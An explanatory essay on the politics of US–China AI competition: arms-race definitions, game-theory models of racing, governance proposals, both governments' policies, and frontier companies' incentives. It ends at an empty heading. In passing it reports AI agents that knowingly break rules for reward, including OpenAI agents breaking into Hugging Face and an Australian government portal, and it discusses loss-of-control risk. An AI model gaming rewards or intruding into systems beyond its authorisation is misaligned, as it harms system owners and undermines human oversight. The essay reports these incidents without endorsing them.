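# The politics of AI competition: who shapes it, what they want, and how an international arms race could be avoided

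## What an AI arms race would be

An AI arms race is a competition in which rival states speed up AI development because each fears the other's progress, leaving both less safe or less secure. Writers on the subject usually mean the United States and China. The worry is older than today's systems. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, argued that whoever built the first general AI could take over the world, and that states racing to build it would skimp on safety to improve their odds.

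### The technology and its pace

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. General-purpose systems handle many kinds of task, whereas a narrow system might only play chess or rank search results. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which remains a theoretical possibility, would greatly exceed humans in nearly all intellectual work. Since 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American document with that phrase in its title may be about ordinary AI systems.

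Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction in ways its developers cannot reverse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, uses the term only for cases with no clear path back to control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a slightly looser wording from Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between those two cases.

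AI capabilities advanced quickly in 2025 and 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The same systems still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. These findings date from before February 2026, so leading systems released since should be at least this capable. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that coding agents played a crucial role in building AI, arguably the start of a cycle in which better AI speeds up AI research. They also pointed to agents that knowingly break rules to get a reward, citing investigations of that year's break-in at the model-sharing company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Forecasts have shortened too.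 Experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many now expect AGI within a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

### Three contests that go by one name

Companies compete for customers, staff and investors. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, said that "arms race" was only a colourful metaphor for competition between firms such as Google and Facebook. The stakes can still be very high. Dafoe thought AI services might tend towards monopoly, because a company with more customers collects more data, which improves its product and attracts more customers. But a firm that loses this contest loses money or goes out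 of business, and no country loses its independence as a result.

Militaries compete to use AI in weapons, intelligence and command. Scholars of international relations have written mostly about this contest, which concerns narrow AI systems. Rendall and colleagues stress the danger that as machines conduct more of a war, commanders will have less time to make decisions in a crisis. The contest has no end point, because an army with better drones this year will need better ones again once its rival catches up.

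States may also compete to be first to build a general system so powerful that its owner could dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the most exact definition in *Against racing to AGI*, where an actor races to AGI if its decisions on frontier AI aim mainly to speed up its own development so that it reaches AGI before others. They add that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race, and that the goal here is a decisive strategic advantage. States would have much less reason to fear losing if AI gave no such advantage.

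It is uncertain whether that finishing line exists. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives three conditions that would all have to hold. Superintelligence would have to bring a very rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones, and rivals would have to fail to stop the project by force or coercion before it succeeded. If AI instead spread gradually through economies, as steam power did, other states could probably keep rough military parity with the leader. Nobody can test any of this in advance, so governments will act on what they believe.

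The three contests are hard to separate in practice because the same companies and chips serve all three. Dafoe remarked in 2018 that a powerful AI agent built for one task can often easily be redirected to another that people consider dangerous. Officials in Beijing may therefore see a product launch in California as a military development.

### When competition becomes an arms race

Any of these contests becomes an arms race when each side speeds up because the other does and both end up less safe. Speed alone doesn't make a contest an arms race. Tomasik himself noted that competition generally speeds up innovation, which is welcome when the product is useful and harmless. The test is whether a state would slow down if its rival did. If it would keep the same pace for the sake of its own hospitals and factories, it is merely developing a technology.

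Beliefs about a rival can fuel an arms race whether or not they are true. Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, which news media everywhere picked up and national-security thinkers took seriously. Putin had made it off the cuff, on television, while talking to Russian students about their science projects. He had gone on to say that Russia would share its AI with the world, but that attracted much less notice. A government that thinks its rival regards AI as strategic has to worry about what the rival will do, even if it does not regard AI as strategic itself, and its precautions then alarm the rival (scholars call this a security dilemma). Talk of a race can therefore help to start one. Rendall and colleagues find such talk well established in the United States but judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence,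 which would mean that the arms race is so far one-sided.

### Why the danger is a collective one

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda that helped to define the field, treats the subject as a problem of politics as much as of engineering. Dafoe divides it into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance, and compares this to building a city, which requires people who know the price and strength of steel, people who know what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might harm one another in getting it, and people who can draw up the plan that all these groups would prefer. The race belongs to AI politics. In Dafoe's account, its defining feature is large gains from relative advantage, which give each competitor a strong incentive to trade away safety, transparency and accountability for a better chance of being ahead.

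In 2018, Dafoe listed four catastrophes that might follow from advanced AI: robust totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and a slow erosion of values as everyone adapts to competition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a similar list, with misuse by malicious actors in place of the erosion of values. Dafoe described the risks as negative externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. For example, if one of 200 countries took a shortcut that raised the risk of a disaster equally bad for all of them, it would keep all the gains from the shortcut but bear only 1/200 of the added expected harm.

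How much this matters depends on how much making a system safe adds to the cost of developing it, which Dafoe left open. On the optimistic view, it adds perhaps 1 to 10%, which competitors can afford even when they are in a hurry. On the middle view, it adds 10 to 100%. On the pessimistic view, it adds more than 100%, so a developer who skips safety spends less than half as much as one who does not.

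### Two games

Game theory reduces the problem to a choice between holding back and racing. Take two states, A and B, that choose without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better, and in each cell A's payoff comes first. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and since the table is symmetrical, it is better for B too. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

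Both sides racing is the only Nash equilibrium in this table, meaning the only outcome from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. If both show restraint, either can move up from 3 to 4 by racing. If only one races, the other can move up from 1 to 2 by racing too.

The trust dilemma, which the literature also calls a stag hunt or assurance game, exchanges the two best payoffs and leaves the rest alone:

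| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now a state whose rival holds back does best to hold back as well, since racing alone would take it from 4 down to 3. Mutual restraint is therefore a Nash equilibrium. So is mutual racing, because a state that stopped while the other carried on would fall from 2 to 1. The mixed outcomes are unstable, as both sides would want to change. The table thus has two stable outcomes, one of them better for everybody, and nothing in the payoffs settles which of them the two states will reach. (There is also an equilibrium in which each side tosses a coin, but the slightest shift in expectations upsets it.)

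Whether A does better by holding back depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. If A puts that probability at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is the better choice when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better by one point however much A trusts B. The threshold of one half depends on the exact payoffs, but the number of stable outcomes depends only on their order.

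The table that fits the real contest depends on how a government values racing while its rival holds back. If it expects to win safely and rule the world afterwards, that is its best outcome, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it thinks a hurried victory might well end in loss of control, which would harm everyone, it may prefer mutual restraint, and its problem is then whether it can trust its rival to do the same. Formal race models replace the choice between racing and holding back with degrees of haste and risk.

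### Norms, agreements, treaties and institutions

Dafoe arranged the political ways to avoid or end a race by how explicit they are. Norms are shared understandings about which visible actions are unacceptable and what consequences they will bring. They can develop without formal consent but tend to be crude. Diplomatic agreements and treaties spell out compliance and enforcement, but require more cooperation. Institutions such as the World Trade Organization add a staff that can clarify doubtful cases, verify compliance and sometimes enforce it. Cooperation often starts with norms and later develops institutions.

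Dafoe conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate on AI under six conditions:

- both sides see a strong interest in an agreement;
- they otherwise trust each other;
- they agree on what compliance would consist of;
- anyone can verify compliance easily, publicly and quickly;
- a state that the other side cheats runs little risk, for instance because a breakout (a secret or sudden return to development) would take a long time to pay off;
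- the incentives to cheat are otherwise low.

Several of these correspond to numbers in the two tables. Trust and verification raise *p*, which helps in a trust dilemma but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A slow breakout raises the payoff of the side left behind. Penalties lower the payoff of racing alone. A sanction that takes 2 points from a lone racer turns the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma into a 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes a second stable outcome. Tomasik mentions that scholars have modelled arms races as repeated prisoner's dilemmas with imperfect information. Repetition can help because a state that cheats has to fear retaliation in later rounds, but this threat does little to deter a state that expects to win decisively in the current one.

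Dafoe thought the last four conditions would be harder to meet for AI than in other fields, though he hoped that technical inventions might ease verification and lengthen breakout times. He was more hopeful about the first two, because the sides might come to see a shared threat to their existence, and because relations between China and the West, which have since worsened, were then fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races.

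Dafoe also sketched four kinds of international body, in order of increasing strength. A safety agency would set standards defining what counts as compliance. A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance and authorise states to punish violations. A stronger body would be able to enforce the rules itself. The strongest would build advanced AI itself, as a monopoly outside the control of the great powers. Its model is the Atomic Development Authority, which American planners proposed after 1945 in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan. The proposal failed, in Dafoe's view largely because of Stalin.

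As Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris, the nuclear comparison has a weakness. Planners in the 1940s could identify steps in producing nuclear fuel that a country would take only if it wanted a bomb, and propose controlling those steps. AI work does not divide so cleanly into dangerous and commercial, and the commercial rewards are far larger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, concludes that traditional arms control suits AGI poorly. Among its alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, a distinction Dafoe thought hard to draw.

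## What the American and Chinese governments want

Whether the United States and China are in an arms race depends partly on what each government hopes to gain from AI and how much it fears the other's progress. The American government describes AI development as a race it must win. The Chinese government has published detailed plans for spreading AI through its economy and making its own chips, and it tells foreign audiences that it wants cooperation. Governments write these plans and statements to persuade, so they are imperfect evidence of intentions. But governments also use them to direct officials and to show companies where money will be available.

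### The American plan

The main statement of American policy is still the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which President Donald Trump ordered in his first week in office. It opens with his declaration that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan was written by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office; David Sacks, then special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser.

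Asia Times' *Trump's AI Action Plan aims for global domination* quotes their reasoning that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits, so America must win this race as it won the space race. Winning in this sense doesn't require anyone to build superintelligence. The comparison with the space race is loose, because that race had a definite end point, the Moon landing, whereas a country that has the largest ecosystem, meaning the most developers, customers and data centres, can later lose it.

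The American government's 2025 plan for AI has over 90 measures for speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and strengthening America's position abroad. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists removing regulations, supporting open-source models (which anyone may download and modify) and making more chips at home. It also lists research into how models reach their answers, evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, and biosecurity. The administration therefore accepted from the start that AI could be dangerous, but treated the danger chiefly as a matter of national security.

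America's AI Action Plan directs agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in the bodies that make international rules, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate in international relations. In the White House's announcement of the plan, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio said that the world should continue to run on American technology. But on 20 November 2026 Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres outside the United States, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. It is hard to see how both policies can succeed, since many foreign governments want the data centres that serve them to be in their own countries.

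The Genesis Mission is the US government's own large AI project. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order directed the Department of Energy to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories in one platform, where AI agents would test hypotheses and automate research. The programme is for using AI in science. The United States has no public project to build AGI, and the government relies on frontier models developed by private companies.

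The American government still has considerable power over those companies. It buys their products, decides who may import their chips, and can investigate them. In a television interview in November 2026, Trump claimed that the Justice Department had threatened the leader of a major AI company with prison, and that the man then completely changed his behaviour. Trump refused to name the man, and the website Freedom Bunker's account of the interview, *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026), does not identify him.

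Access to a model can also depend on nationality. In June 2026 foreign nationals briefly lost access to the top models of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. Unlike limits on chip sales, this suspension stopped foreigners from using finished American models. A lasting restriction like this would make it harder for rivals to copy American systems, but it would also give allies a reason to look for a supplier they could depend on.

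### Why Washington wants to be first

American officials give several reasons for wanting to lead in AI, which would not all justify the same policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made an argument from defence on 20 November 2026 (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He said that foreign models, most of them Chinese, were multiplying, that every AI-based attack came from them, and that America's best protection was for its own laboratories to stay at the frontier. The claim about attacks is wrong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July and, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, also got into an Australian government portal. Better American models may well help defenders, but they are also a source of attacks.

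Money is another reason. After the Shenzhen summit, Frudd also reports, Trump told a reporter that he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The military has its own interest in AI. In September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

A more general fear of coming second underlies these reasons. In the November interview Trump put China a year behind and said that if America did not have AI, China would, leaving the United States at an "unbelievable disadvantage". On 20 November he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Taken literally, the remark means that the first country to build a decisive AI system would end up far better off than the loser. That belief would put America in the prisoner's dilemma, unless it also feared losing control of what it builds.

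But "SI" can mean AI of any kind. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that "SI" has been the standard term in most official documents since Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026. Trump may therefore have meant only that the country with the best AI industry will prosper, and a reader in Beijing cannot be certain which he meant.

### Guardrails, but not binding rules

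The administration has resisted binding rules since its first day, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and by June it had removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that September that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. According to an essay in China Focus, China supported multilateral oversight at the same meeting, and each country had held roughly the opposite position two years earlier.

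Trump has opposed rules at home as well. In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews describes the plan as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Under the plan, the federal government would favour states with few AI rules when handing out money. In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

When several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump spoke of a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also argued that slowing down could give China an advantage, and that the government already had enough regulatory and criminal powers to act against a company that misbehaved, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*. On 24 September, before receiving the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington, he said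 he wanted AI left "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

His tone then softened. Within a week he had signed a voluntary safety accord with the largest technology companies, and on 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials meant to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of technology and the director of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The Force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do.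 It must also study how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents. Trump said its first task is to ensure that America continues to lead the world, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". A group with that assignment could recommend safety rules, but probably only ones it expects to slow AI development very little.

At a rally in Arizona on 14 October, Trump said that AI could become "too super" and needed watching, as 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reports. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, he said that he did not mind guardrails, so long as they did not put America in a "deep second position". Eleven days later, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" and would let nothing stifle the technology. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit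 in China* (2026) also quotes him calling AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that he did not say what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

These statements fit together better as a view about who should be in charge. Trump objects to rules written by an international body or an American state, and to any rule that might let China overtake the United States. He accepts controls that he can apply or withdraw himself, such as a call from the Justice Department, a voluntary promise from companies or an understanding with Xi. Such controls can take effect quickly, but a rival has little reason to rely on them, because Trump or the next president can drop them. Trump may also have simply changed his emphasis as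 the politics changed. His party had lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

### Divisions in Washington

Trump's cabinet disagrees about China. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling it American chips, Bessent is more hawkish, and Trump acknowledges both views. The American right is also divided over the risks of AI. Sacks has attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump in September that the predictions of doom were inconsistent with America winning the race. *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), an article on the conservative opinion site PJ Media, quotes both men but criticises Trump for calling the warnings a hoax.

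Democrats have moved towards stricter AI rules. Barack Obama called for laws and regulations in September. Kamala Harris asked for a responsible slowdown, a federal oversight body and an international agreement that includes China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari went furthest, demanding in November that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills to preserve human judgement in warfare, but Congress has passed neither.

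TheWrap's *Trump Grilled on Midterm Losses, His Own Mortality in ‘60 Minutes’ Interview* reports that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They can hold hearings and refuse funding, though a president can veto their bills. Voters of both parties also opposed the unlimited building of data centres, and Trump has replied that towns should make developers pay instead of shutting them out. All this makes American policy in two years' time difficult for China to predict. A promise from the present government might not last, and neither might its hostility to international rules.

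### China's plans for AI

China's ambition to lead in AI predates current American policy. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of becoming the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030. Later documents cover in more detail how the country should use AI. In August 2025 the State Council announced the AI Plus initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The guideline does not explain exactly how officials should measure these percentages. But they are targets for adoption, which a ministry could meet without having the world's best model.

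The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, takes the same approach. In its recommendations for the plan, published in October 2025, the Communist Party called for fully carrying out AI Plus and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry. It also called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several technologies, listing chips first. Both aims have obvious economic grounds. As China's working-age population shrinks, each worker needs to produce more, and the country's manufacturers face strong competition abroad.

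China also wants self-sufficiency in chips so that the United States cannot use them as a means of pressure. American limits on chip sales have made this more urgent. The state's largest semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024, and in 2025 regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed them. Bessent has since spoken of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own. He estimates in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the Chinese are probably many years behind. He was defending a policy, but the low orders do suggest that Beijing will accept slower AI development now in return for independence later, which would make little sense if it expected the race to end within two or three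 years.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told Voice of America that China's People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to speed up decisions and act before its enemies can. American commanders are seeking the same advantage.

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan for foreign audiences on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. It supports a central role for the United Nations, common standards, joint work on safety testing, and help for poorer countries that want to build their own AI. China also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation alongside the plan. These ideas serve Chinese interests as well as general ones. China can find partners among developing countries in a body where every state has a voice, and common rules might restrain American companies more than American policy does. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China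 are quietly talking AI guardrails*, adds that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI.

### Control, stability and the refusal to slow down

China has had binding national rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, since August 2023, although Trump said in the November interview that it had no guardrails. The American federal government has nothing comparable. The Chinese rules require companies to keep their public services in line with "core socialist values" and prevent them from producing material that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

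These rules protect the Party's control over information, but they do much less about the dangers that frontier developers worry about. They explicitly exempt research on models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a laboratory could train a highly capable system for its own use without having to follow them. China's official safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control, but its guidance is voluntary.

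In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, that AI brought risks never seen before, and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated the call in Shanghai in July 2026 and said that AI should always remain under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's Foreign Ministry, he made the same request to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. The ministry's account didn't describe how this would be achieved. Xi has good reason to be sincere, because the Party couldn't control an AI system that was beyond human control.

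This concern has not made Beijing willing to slow down. In September 2026, while the heads of American companies were calling for a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry rejected one. AI Plus helps explain the refusal, because a general slowdown would delay the productivity gains the government is counting on. A country that is behind also has reason to distrust a proposal to stop from those ahead, because a freeze would preserve their lead. Trump described the Chinese position correctly on this point.

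### Divisions in Beijing

Disagreements inside the Chinese government are harder to see because ministers rarely argue in public, but its agencies have different jobs. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates AI Plus, has to get AI into factories and offices. The Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet, has to keep models from producing banned content. Its caution can delay products that the planners want everyone to use.

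Chinese local governments compete to attract AI companies and data centres, often with subsidies, and the results can be wasteful. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Much of the spending comes from officials competing with other provinces, which people in Washington often overlook when they talk about a single national effort.

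Chinese researchers have some influence on safety policy through the state. In February 2025 several leading institutions formed the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, whose members include two agencies with direct government ties. An essayist in China Focus thinks this helps Chinese researchers get listened to at home more than their American counterparts do. But foreigners cannot easily tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent opinion or an official one.

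### Are they racing for the same thing?

Many Americans assume that China is racing them to superintelligence. Those who doubt it point mainly to Chinese policy documents. AI Plus sets targets for AI use, and the five-year plan focuses on industrial applications and chips. Xi told the Politburo at the same April 2025 session that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. Chinese companies have also published many of their best models for anyone to download, and a state that expected one system to give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to allow this. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing yet.

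Those who think there is a race can point to China's AI companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies, said that AGI was now a certainty and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) on cloud computing and AI within three years. The founder of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable model surprised American investors in January 2025, has also said that AGI is his goal.

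China's Politburo called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023, and the city of Beijing adopted measures to promote it a month later. The city also hosts a state-backed institute devoted to the subject. In January 2025, state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, in addition to the country's much larger chip fund.

This evidence is inconclusive. Wu was speaking at a conference for customers of Alibaba's cloud business, where a promise of superintelligence is good advertising, though he may also believe it. The national AI fund is less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone had promised, so it looks more like support for an industry than a crash programme. The Politburo's phrase is ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can equally mean general-purpose AI, which would include any modern chatbot.

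The open models don't settle the question either. A company that is behind may release its models openly to win users and attract engineers, then stop once it catches up. The emphasis on applications is similarly ambiguous, because China has been short of advanced chips, and a country that cannot train the largest models has reason to make good use of smaller ones. If the shortage is the main reason for AI Plus, Chinese policy could change once the factories deliver enough chips. If the main reason is that Chinese leaders see AI as an industrial technology like electricity, more chips will go into hospitals and car plants. The disagreement is largely about which reason is the main one, and the published plans are compatible with both.

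Official texts also leave out secret military work, and they cannot show what Xi would do if American companies seemed close to a decisive breakthrough. They change slowly, while a government can redirect its computing power within months. Beijing's actions would be better evidence. If it gathered its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, forbade those laboratories to publish their models and put them under military security, it would be reasonable to conclude that it had begun a race to superintelligence. So far, its public policy of spreading chips, subsidies and models widely suggests that it has not.

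Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racer as an actor whose main aim is to reach AGI first. By that definition, the public evidence does not show that the Chinese government is racing. The evidence that the US government is racing is stronger but also incomplete, because its plan concerns markets and standards, while American companies have set out to build superintelligence. In both countries, it is mainly companies that pursue this most extreme goal. Even so, a government can end up with a superintelligence it never planned for if it lets its companies continue.

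The two governments differ in how much their pace depends on each other. Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would overtake America, so a Chinese halt would remove much of his objection, although the money at stake would remain. China would probably pursue AI Plus at the same pace whatever America did, because it wants the productivity gains for their own sake. Its drive for chips is more reactive, since American restrictions have made it so urgent. The rivalry is therefore most like an arms race in chips and military AI, where each side is responding to the other, and least like one in the ordinary economic uses of AI.

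The two governments' interests conflict on some questions and coincide on others:

| Question | United States | China | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads in AI | Must stay first | Wants to be a world centre of innovation by 2030 | Conflict |
| Advanced chips | Wants to limit Chinese access | Wants independence from American suppliers | Conflict |
| Technology in other countries | Wants the world to run on American systems | Offers open-source models and help with building capacity | Conflict |
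| Who makes international rules | Rejects global governance | Wants a central role for the United Nations | Conflict |
| Speed in war | Is expanding autonomous forces | Wants to decide faster than its enemies | Conflict |
| Human involvement in major military action | Agreed in November 2026, according to Bessent | Has called for human control, without publishing military terms | Coincide, though no written statement records the agreement |
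| AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons | Fears attacks, and blames Chinese models | Fears attacks, and wants early warning | Coincide, except on who is to blame |
| Loss of control | Trump says AI may become "too super" but doubts the worst warnings | Xi wants AI always under human control | Coincide in principle |
| A general slowdown | Rejects it for fear of falling behind | Rejects it | Coincide, in favour of speed |

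## What the leading AI companies want, and how they compete

Neither government wants a general slowdown, but companies mostly decide how fast frontier AI advances. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Competition has weakened some of these companies' safety promises. But after several accidents in 2026, a number of the American companies began asking for a way to slow down together.

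### Money, staff and official favour

Frontier models cost so much to train that most developers depend on investors, who expect fast growth. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. In November it was preparing to go public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that OpenAI also filed confidentially for a share sale that summer. Shareholders who paid such prices will not readily let a company skip a generation of models. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and need outside investors less, but they risk losing users to other companies' chatbots.

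Larger technology companies profit from this growth too. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A long pause would probably hurt these investors as well as the developers.

Companies also compete for a small number of skilled researchers. Many of these researchers worry about AI, so a reputation for caution helps with recruitment. Some companies include safety aims in their founding documents. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes, commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to AGI before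 it does. OpenAI has not yet done this, and the charter lets OpenAI judge which projects qualify.

American developers need the government's goodwill because officials can keep their products off the market. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes a secret licensing system that grew out of a 2 June executive order. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

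Chinese developers want customers and engineers too, and they need advanced chips, which Nvidia would like to sell them. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, White House officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. The administration considered acting against Chinese open models but held back after American technology companies objected. The Center for American Progress points out that, as a result, Chinese open models face fewer restrictions in the United States than American ones.

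### Lobbying, elections and the argument from China

Companies often tell American officials that rules would help China. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, and argued that America could lose the race if Chinese companies trained on copyrighted material and American ones were not free to. Officials have taken up this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

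AI companies, their executives and their investors also support their lobbying by spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry therefore doesn't lobby as a bloc, though far more of this early money went to opponents of regulation.

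Anthropic also uses the argument from China, but for different ends. In December 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. But Amodei also wrote that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supported three bills to tighten controls on chips. His version of the argument is more persuasive than Bessent's, because if China is a year behind, as Trump has said, a rule that delays American companies by two months would not give China the lead.

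### How rivalry wears down a promise

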